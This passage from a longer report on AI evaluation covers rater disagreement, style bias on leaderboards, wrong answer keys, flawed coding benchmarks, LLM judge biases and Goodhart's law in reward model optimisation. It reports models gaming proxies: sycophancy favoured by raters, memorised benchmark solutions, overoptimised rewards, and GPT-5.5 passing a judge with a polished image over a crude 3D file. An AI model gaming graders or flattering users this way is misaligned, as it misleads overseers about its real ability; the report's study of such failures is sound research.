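Now suppose one answer in ten contains a plausible falsehood that fools every rater, and each rater independently misjudges another tenth of the answers. Each rater is still right 80% of the time, but a vote can't be right more than 90% of the time.

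| Raters | All mistakes independent | Half of mistakes shared |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Very many | 100% | 90.0% |

Majority voting makes labels less accurate on items that mislead most raters. If 70% of people would believe a false claim, a majority of three raters will believe it 78% of the time, and a majority of a large crowd almost always will.

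### Experts and non-experts

Freitag and colleagues checked crowd scores against expert judgement. They took ten translations of each text from WMT 2020, including some by humans, and gave them to professional translators, who could see the source text and the whole document. The translators marked up to five errors in each segment (roughly a sentence) and labelled each error by type and severity. A major error counted for 5 penalty points, most minor errors for 1, and a segment too garbled to analyse for 25. Three translators scored each segment, and the researchers averaged their scores.

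They also asked crowd workers and a separate group of professionals to score the translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6. The table gives the ranks of four of the ten Chinese-to-English translations. WMT ranked only nine of the ten.

| Translation | WMT crowd | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
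| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

WMT's crowd workers ranked one of the two human translations last. Professionals who marked errors ranked it second, behind the other human translation, and gave it 3.6 penalty points per segment, compared with 5.0 for the best machine translation system. The two rankings were negatively correlated overall. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

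Comparing the two groups who used the 0–6 scale shows that the detailed method was not the main reason for the difference. Professionals produced nearly the same ranking with either method. They rated each segment three times, however, while the crowd rated each only once. Crowd scores were also closer together. In English to German, the best and worst translations were 0.46 points apart according to the crowd and 1.84 points apart according to the professionals.

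The professional translators varied in strictness. For Chinese to English, their average penalties ranged from 3.5 to 6.3 points, while the machine systems' averages ranged only from 5.0 to 5.9. This did little harm to the comparison because each translator scored all ten versions of the same documents, so a strict translator penalized every system more heavily.

Those translation systems are now old, and more recent comparisons in other fields have mixed results. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and licensed therapists both rated LLMs' answers above those written by therapists. They judged qualities such as clarity, encouragement and respect, which any reader can see in the text, unlike medical accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same answers to 30 health questions, but only the physicians rated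 accuracy and potential harm. The lay raters scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice.

In management, experts who had hours to read graded human answers above the models' answers. For 33 of the EuroExec questions, Arnal and colleagues asked each question's author to write an ideal answer, which other experts graded without knowing its origin. The human answers solved 92.4% of these questions, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 39.4%. The test somewhat favours humans, because authors had to rewrite their questions or checklists until a weaker model did badly enough. No lay people rated the answers, so the study cannot show whether they would have noticed the difference.

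### What raises a rating besides quality

Longer answers tend to win votes. On Scale AI's leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Length affected EuroExec's experts much less, with a correlation of only about 0.1 between an answer's length and their scores. The questions and models were also different, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

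Formatting has a similar association with votes. Zilinskas and colleagues found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. Between two evenly matched models, that raises the chance of a win from 50% to 54%. Headers, lists and emoji had smaller associations. These features tend to appear together in long answers, so their separate contributions are uncertain. The figure for bold text fell to 11% once the analysis included length and language, and it was 3% when users had exchanged several messages before voting. Perhaps these users had read the answers more carefully, but they may also differ from other users in other ways.

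Tone also affects ratings. In *Sentiment Control*, an analysis by Arena, the company behind the best-known chatbot leaderboard, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A confident tone could similarly sway readers who cannot check a claim and have to go by how it sounds. Scale AI found that users also preferred answers that took longer to load, possibly because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought.

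Raters may also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters scored GPT-4o slightly above the newer GPT-5 on almost every quality except sycophancy. This result is consistent with flattery raising GPT-4o's other scores, but it is weak evidence because the two models differ in many ways.

Most of these results are correlations, and a long or well-organised answer may really be better. Wu and Aji avoided this problem in *Style Over Substance* by giving crowd workers and experts deliberately flawed answers to rate. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Some raters evidently judged what they could see without checking any facts. Models trained to please raters pick up the same features. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training on English-language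 preferences made one model's answers much longer and more heavily formatted.

### Adjusting leaderboards for style

Leaderboards try to remove the effect of style by regression. The usual method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024); LMSYS is the research group that launched Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

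The regression estimates γ mainly from differences between votes on the same models. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, γ for length is positive. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer, and γ is 0.25. The log odds of a 60% win rate are 0.41. Subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.16, so the regression predicts that A would win 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

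LMSYS adjusted its ranking for response length, headers, bold text and lists. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the other coefficients exceeded 0.031. *RSI Arena* (2026) gives two newer estimates for length, 0.17 and 0.39, both uncertain enough to be consistent with the earlier one. It also reports that Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

The adjustment can change a model's standing substantially. These are some of the largest changes on Chatbot Arena in 2024 and in the Compar:IA votes. The Compar:IA figures are for formatting alone.

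| Model | Leaderboard | Raw rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Grok-2 mini | Chatbot Arena | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | Chatbot Arena | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Chatbot Arena | 16 | 10 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | Compar:IA | 3 | 24 |
| GPT-5.3 | Compar:IA | 45 | 27 |

When Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's own website, which adjusts for length and formatting, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to first in July 2026.

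The regression cannot show whether it removed a bias or a real difference in quality, though the result may look like a correction to anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the best model. In an example from LMSYS, explaining each step of a reasoning question makes an answer longer and may also make it better. If voters reward the better reasoning, the regression still attributes part of the win to length, and the adjusted ranking penalises the model for explaining its work.

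Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusted rankings did not agree better with benchmarks that do not use votes. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but each drop was small enough to be chance. The test also left out GPT-5.3 and some other models that had moved far in the rankings, because the index had no matching scores for them. To separate bias from quality, researchers would need an experiment that changes an answer's presentation but not its content.

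Regression is easier to justify for features that cannot affect quality. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a correction for voters who favoured the answer on the left in one type of comparison. Being on the left does not make an answer better, so the correction removes no real difference in quality. For style, it is safer to show rankings with and without the adjustment, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend and Arena does for four of its leaderboards. Readers can then see whether a model's high rank depends on an assumption about style.

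### Rater error and real disagreement

Raters may disagree because one of them has made a mistake or because they want different things. A translator who overlooks a wrong date would change their score if somebody pointed it out. But if one reader wants a quick answer and another wants a full explanation, both can be right about which answer serves them better, and more time or training would not make them agree.

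A single label misdescribes this second case. Suppose 60% of users prefer model A's short answers and 40% prefer model B's detailed ones. Each model is the better choice for some users, but a majority vote labels A as better and treats the other 40% as mistaken. Collecting more votes only makes that result look more certain. Averages have the same problem. An answer that half of the raters score 5 out of 5 and the other half score 1 gets the same average as an answer that everyone scores 3.

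*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that raters disagreed when they compared scientific texts with LLM-rewritten versions. On average, they slightly preferred the LLM's versions for authenticity. But some raters clearly favoured the human originals on authenticity and trustworthiness, while others strongly favoured the LLM's versions.

Evaluators often find it hard to tell which kind of disagreement they are dealing with. One EuroExec question called for a memo to the board of a German grocery chain about expanding into Italy. Two experts graded the same answer on five qualities, and one gave it an average of 4.2 out of 5 while the other gave it 1.8. The mean of 3.0 just meets the benchmark's threshold for those scores, although neither expert thought the answer was borderline. Yet they almost agreed on the checklist, where one counted 2 of the 8 required points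 and the other 1.5.

Experts also agreed more on the checklist across the benchmark. The correlation between two experts' scores was 0.52 for the checklist and 0.29 for the five general qualities. Some of the disagreement probably came from broad terms such as "reasoning" and "communication", which each expert could interpret differently. More specific questions reduce this disagreement, but somebody still has to decide which points belong on the checklist.

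Evaluators can look for other clues to why ratings differ. If a rater judges the same item twice and gives different answers, at least some of the variation is random error. Factual mistakes should become rarer when raters see the evidence. Differences in taste and strictness will remain after both checks, but a strict rater marks every system down, whereas a rater with different tastes may rank them differently.

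Differences in what raters want matter for any method that uses human ratings to correct a cheaper proxy. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, assumes that human ratings are the gold standard of "some well defined construct". If raters want different things, "a good answer" is not well defined until the evaluator specifies who the answer is for, and an LLM judge that agrees with one group of raters will seem wrong to another.

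### When preference is the target

For some products, user preference may be what the evaluator wants to measure. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, call human preferences "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility" in open-ended conversation. They argue that standard benchmarks barely distinguished models trained to be helpful assistants from the original models, although users strongly preferred the assistants. If somebody asks for a birthday poem, the better poem is the one they like more. On this view, clear headings and a friendly tone are part of the product, and adjusting for style removes something that users value.

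The argument works best when users can see everything that matters. A person who asks about a drug dose or a contract clause wants the answer to be right but often cannot tell whether it is. Participants in the mental health study showed some awareness of this. They rated the LLMs' answers highly but were unsure how well they would work in therapy.

Even when preference is the target, the votes have to come from the right people and tasks. The median age of Scale AI's voters was 31, and 88.6% had a college degree. Most of their prompts were conversational, and only 12.4% involved coding. Versions of Claude that spent longer reasoning beat the standard versions on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to give the reasoning versions an advantage in the overall ranking. That ranking may be right for a company that wants a model for everyday conversation, but it could lead a company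 with hard technical problems to choose the wrong version.

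## Answer keys, test suites and LLM judges

Human raters often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and experts who can are slow and expensive. Developers therefore test correctness mostly with automatic graders, which compare an answer with a key, run a program against tests, or use another language model to judge the answer. These graders can process thousands of answers cheaply, but they repeat any mistakes in the keys, tests and instructions that people gave them.

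### Answer keys

A grader with an answer key compares a model's final answer with the key and outputs a match or a mismatch. It can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Better software can fix that problem, but it can't fix a wrong entry in the key or a question with two right answers.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio for wrong labels. They used a classifier to flag items where its confident prediction differed from the recorded label, and crowd workers confirmed an error in about half of them. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, at least 6% were. These figures are minimums because the workers checked only flagged items. Larger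 models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, which inflated their scores.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) examines errors in the general-knowledge test MMLU. Reviewers reread 5,700 questions from all 57 subjects (released as MMLU-Redux) and estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Some questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, while others had several correct options, no correct option, or unclear wording.

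An error rate of a few percent in the answer key matters little while models fail a third of the questions, but it accounts for most of the recorded failures once they answer nearly every question correctly. The table is based on the assumptions that 3% of the key is wrong and that models never match a wrong entry.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent mistakes caused by the key |
|---:|---:|---:|
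| 70% | 67.9% | 7% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 21% |
| 98% | 95.1% | 60% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 86% |

If 3% of the entries in an answer key are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%. Any higher score would mean the model had matched some of the wrong entries, either because it made the same mistakes or because it had seen the key in training. The wrong entries also hide improvement. A model whose true accuracy rises from 98% to 99.5% makes a quarter as many mistakes, but its measured mistakes fall by less than a third.

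In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned fifteen benchmarks to produce what they called "platinum" benchmarks. They ran several leading models, read every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the answer key, and corrected or removed the faulty questions. Leading models still made mistakes on the remaining questions, including elementary mathematics problems, so wrong keys had not caused all of their earlier failures. This method reduces the number of questions people have to read, but it misses any wrong key entry that all the models match.

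Harder benchmarks can have more errors in their answer keys, partly because of how their makers select questions. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, models answer 80% of the others correctly, and the makers keep only questions the models seem to get wrong. They keep all the faulty questions but only a fifth of the sound ones, so wrong keys make up 5 / (5 + 19), or 21%, of the final benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, used this kind of filter. FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the key on about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

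### Test suites

Coding benchmarks usually grade a program by running tests, short pieces of code that call the program and check what it returns. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how this works in SWE-bench, whose tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and the text of an issue, such as a bug report, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass and are run again to confirm that the change didn't break anything they cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

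Tests accept wrong code when they leave out the cases where it fails. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year will pass tests for 2023 and 2024, but it is wrong for 1900. Tests also reject correct code when they check for something the task did not ask for. In one SWE-bench task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. Another task comes from a change that fixed three problems in a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three even though the task description covers only one.

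#### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Code that does what the issue asks may still be unusable. Project maintainers also expect a change to be readable, follow the project's conventions and include documentation and tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with this broader standard.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge into the project's main code. Four of these attempts had passed all the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The staff estimated that fixing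 these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, whereas the original developers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task. So the agent had done useful work, but the pass rate overstated how much of it was finished.

In the later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 pull requests, or proposed changes, that five models had written to address 95 issues. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which had been merged, and accepted only 68%.

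METR used this 68% as a baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR counted that as 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good changes (a sensitivity of 0.68) and reject all bad ones (a specificity of 1). If they sometimes accept bad changes, the adjusted rates are too high and the real gap is larger.

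Some of the rejected changes had only stylistic problems, but others did not fix the issue or broke other code. Few acceptable changes failed the tests. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed, they found acceptable ones for only 1 of 27 issues.

The study does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise a change after a reviewer comments on it. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Acceptance rates seemed to improve about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level and mostly disappeared when METR included only the best models of their time.

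Some newer benchmarks build maintainers' standards into the grading. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores code against weighted criteria, and a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero. Open-source maintainers wrote the criteria for the first version. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third to last among six models. The new version has larger tasks as well as stricter criteria, so the change in ranking may not be due to the grading. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how such tools are compared.

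#### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

To remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks in 2024. It kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to early 2026, the best score on it rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks.

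| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---:|
| Tests require particular implementation details | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

This amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. The 16% figure may be too low, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that were difficult for o3. They would have missed tasks that are easy to pass because the tests are too lax.

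A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6%, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's ID.

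These flaws create differential error. A model that writes a correct fix from the description alone may fail because it uses a different name from the one in the original fix, while a model that has memorized the original fix passes. Two equally skilled models can therefore get different scores because one was trained on more of the solutions.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after another audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

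The top score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means passing 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound even by the lower count of broken tasks, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Lax tests probably explain some of these, as insufficient test coverage was the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Models could have passed others by remembering the original solution, although OpenAI had found less evidence of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

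Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail. This would include the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Buyers could then see whether a model's lead depends on faulty tasks.

### Work judged by people

The Remote Labor Index uses human judgement instead of tests. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators compare each AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the agent's work to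 be at least as good.

The table shows the rise in this rate. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the others from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---:|
| Best agent when the index was released | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
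| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The increase reflects both better models and a stronger set-up than earlier models had. The Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Small differences in the table are also uncertain, such as the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

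The evaluators' acceptance is a closer measure of usefulness than a test result, but it is still a proxy, because the evaluators are not the clients who commissioned the work and the projects come with clear instructions and all the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that AI could do a whole job. Epoch AI tested something closer to a job by giving models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

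### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs neither an answer key nor a test suite, so it can grade essays, advice and other open-ended work. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe it as a function that takes an item to evaluate and some supporting context and returns a verdict. The context might include grading instructions, source documents or a reference answer. Evaluators use three main formats:

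- In single grading, the judge gives one answer a score, such as 7 out of 10. This needs only one call to the judge per answer, but small differences in quality may not change the score. Zheng and colleagues also warn that scores may shift when the evaluator changes the judge.
- In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This can reveal smaller differences, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Ten models make 45 pairs, and 100 models make 4,950.
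- In rubric grading, the judge checks the answer against a list of specific criteria, and a formula turns the results into a score. The evaluator can see which criteria an answer failed, but the judge may give no credit for a good quality that nobody put on the list.

#### Position, length and self-preference

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues measured the LLM-judge biases that evaluators still check for. To test whether the order of two answers affects the judge's verdict, they used the same model to generate pairs of very similar answers and showed the judge each pair in both orders.

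| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

This was a hard test, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. Position bias can still reverse a comparison between models of different quality. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 30% of comparisons, regardless of content, and judges the rest fairly. A model that deserves to win 40% of the time will win 58% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) if its answer always comes first.

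Putting the answers in random order removes this advantage. The weaker model then wins 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 43%, of comparisons. The ranking is right again, but the gap between the models is smaller than it should be. A stricter solution is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and count a win only if both verdicts agree.

One test of length bias used 23 answers that contained a list, each padded with a reworded copy of its list that added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. The difference suggests that length bias depends heavily on the judge, so an evaluator who changes judges should repeat the test.

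Self-preference is harder to measure. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate, but GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. The judges also favoured some other models, and the data were too limited to establish a bias towards their own answers.

These percentages describe judges that newer models have long since replaced. Work on 2026 models suggests that judges are also too generous to work that looks professional. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, found that judges of code gave too much credit for tidy structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to faults that would appear only when the code ran. One judge's ratings on a five-point scale were off by an average of 0.96 points, slightly worse than the 0.92 that would have resulted from giving every project a 3. Six rounds of rewriting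 the judge's instructions brought only limited gains. The study was small, with 54 code directories. Engineers scored only 15 of them, and a model trained to match the engineers supplied the other reference scores.

#### What the judge can see

A judge cannot find an error without the information that would reveal it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give the example of a system that looks up relevant passages before it replies. A user asked the typical price of adding a storey to a house. The system found three passages but replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it found that one gave a price range.

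The researchers measured this effect with three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a collection of claims that were supposed to follow from a source text, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source did much better than the best judge without it. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.55–0.59.

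More context does not always help, however. When judges checked news summaries, seeing the original article raised their precision (the share of reported errors that were real), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Many different summaries of an article can be good, so the judges may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. With only the most relevant 11% of the source text, the judges found 98% as many errors as they did with the full text.

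Sometimes the information a judge needs is not in any document. A judge that reads only an agent's report of fixing a file, for example, cannot check whether the file changed. You et al. survey judges that are agents and can open files, run code or search for facts before they decide. They found that the improvement over ordinary judges was uneven, at least on benchmarks that mostly measure preferences.

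The Center for AI Safety built an agent of this kind to grade the Remote Labor Index. The agent opened the work in real applications and compared it with the professional's version. The team set the agent's pass threshold so that its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The same agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, whereas human evaluators had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%.

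The judge's false positive rate must therefore have risen sharply. It passed about 3% of the earlier models' work, so it can have passed at most about 3% of their unacceptable work. It must have passed at least 12% of GPT-5.5's unacceptable projects, even if it also passed every acceptable one. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge could catch this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, which requires the computer skills that current agents are worst at. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it was more useful for comparing them than for estimating how much work they could do.

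#### Agreement with experts and where judges do well

How closely LLM judges match human judgments depends on the type of work. The results below use different measures, so they show the range but do not rank the fields precisely.

| Work | Comparison with people |
|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations (2023) | GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another |
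| Claims based on a source text (2026) | J of 0.55 to 0.59 when the judge saw the source |
| Professional tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark | Agreement with experts about 5 points lower than experts' agreement with one another |
| Code quality (2026) | Average error of 0.96 on a five-point scale, mostly against a model's reference scores |
| Freelance projects (2026) | Acceptance rates 2.3 and 2.9 times too high for two new models |

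Agreement is highest in conversation partly because the target is preference and the judge has access to everything a human rater sees. For correctness, judges do best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge given the right passage, for example, only has to compare a claim with the text, and a small model is sometimes enough for this. Kumar and colleagues found that a small model trained only to check whether one statement follows from another caught 92.7% of the errors in text based on a source, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge. But the small model did little better than chance on summaries, which reword their sources.

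An LLM judge can misgrade answers to problems that it can solve. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to such problems in elementary mathematics, apparently because the answers misled it. With the ordinary instructions, it failed in 14 of 20 grading attempts. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and having it first solve the problem separately and then use its own solution as a reference reduced them to 3.

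## What happens when systems are optimised against a proxy

The errors described so far arise even when nobody is trying to raise the score, but developers usually are. They train models to please raters and pass tests, then use scores to choose which version to release. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators in the same decade. He thought achievement tests could measure schooling well, but not once high scores became the goal of teaching. The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997.

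### Why high scores are misleading

Suppose a proxy score is an item's true value plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an item scores 4, its expected true value is 2. The true value and the noise contribute to the total in exactly the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. More generally, when the averages are zero,

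expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

With a quarter as much noise variance, an item that scores 4 has an expected true value of 3.2.

A gold set drawn at random would not reveal this bias, because the noise averages zero across a random sample. The bias appears when somebody picks items for their high scores, because those items tend to have noise that raised their scores. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 100 items can expect a score of about 3.5 but a true value of only about 1.8. That is still much better than the 0 expected from picking at random, though worse than the 2.5 expected from picking by true value.

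Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that with noise of this kind, harder selection always yields a higher true value. Other errors can make the true value fall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
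|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On ordinary answers, the proxy's correlation with true acceptability is 0.88, compared with 0.71 in the noise example. But the worst answer gets the highest reward. The next table shows the results of best-of-n sampling, in which a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

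| Answers generated | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The reward keeps rising, but acceptability peaks early and then falls well below its starting point. An evaluator might get no warning, because a gold set of 50 ordinary answers has a 36% chance of containing no example of the third answer.

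In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on the tail of its error, or how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimising too far is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. Long-tailed errors make harm more likely, and a small gold set is unlikely to contain any of the very large ones.

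### Extreme outputs, broken causal links and gaming

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise them. Gao and colleagues illustrate two of the mechanisms with a reward based partly on answer length.

- Regressional: the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, so selection partly picks out noise, as in the first example above.
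- Extremal: optimisation produces outputs unlike those on which the proxy worked. Longer answers may be better within the usual range, but a model that learns to maximise length will go far beyond it.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing one does not change the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative.
- Adversarial: somebody, or the system itself, deliberately games the proxy.

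*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional kind the easiest to deal with, because an evaluator who knows how noisy the scores are can shrink them, as in the formula above. Shrinking does not help with the other three. Extremal failures are particularly hard to anticipate, because a system's behaviour may change sharply as optimisation increases.

### Optimising against a reward model

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Measuring how far the chatbot's answers depart from what people want would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used another model in place of the people.

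The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked its scores from the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

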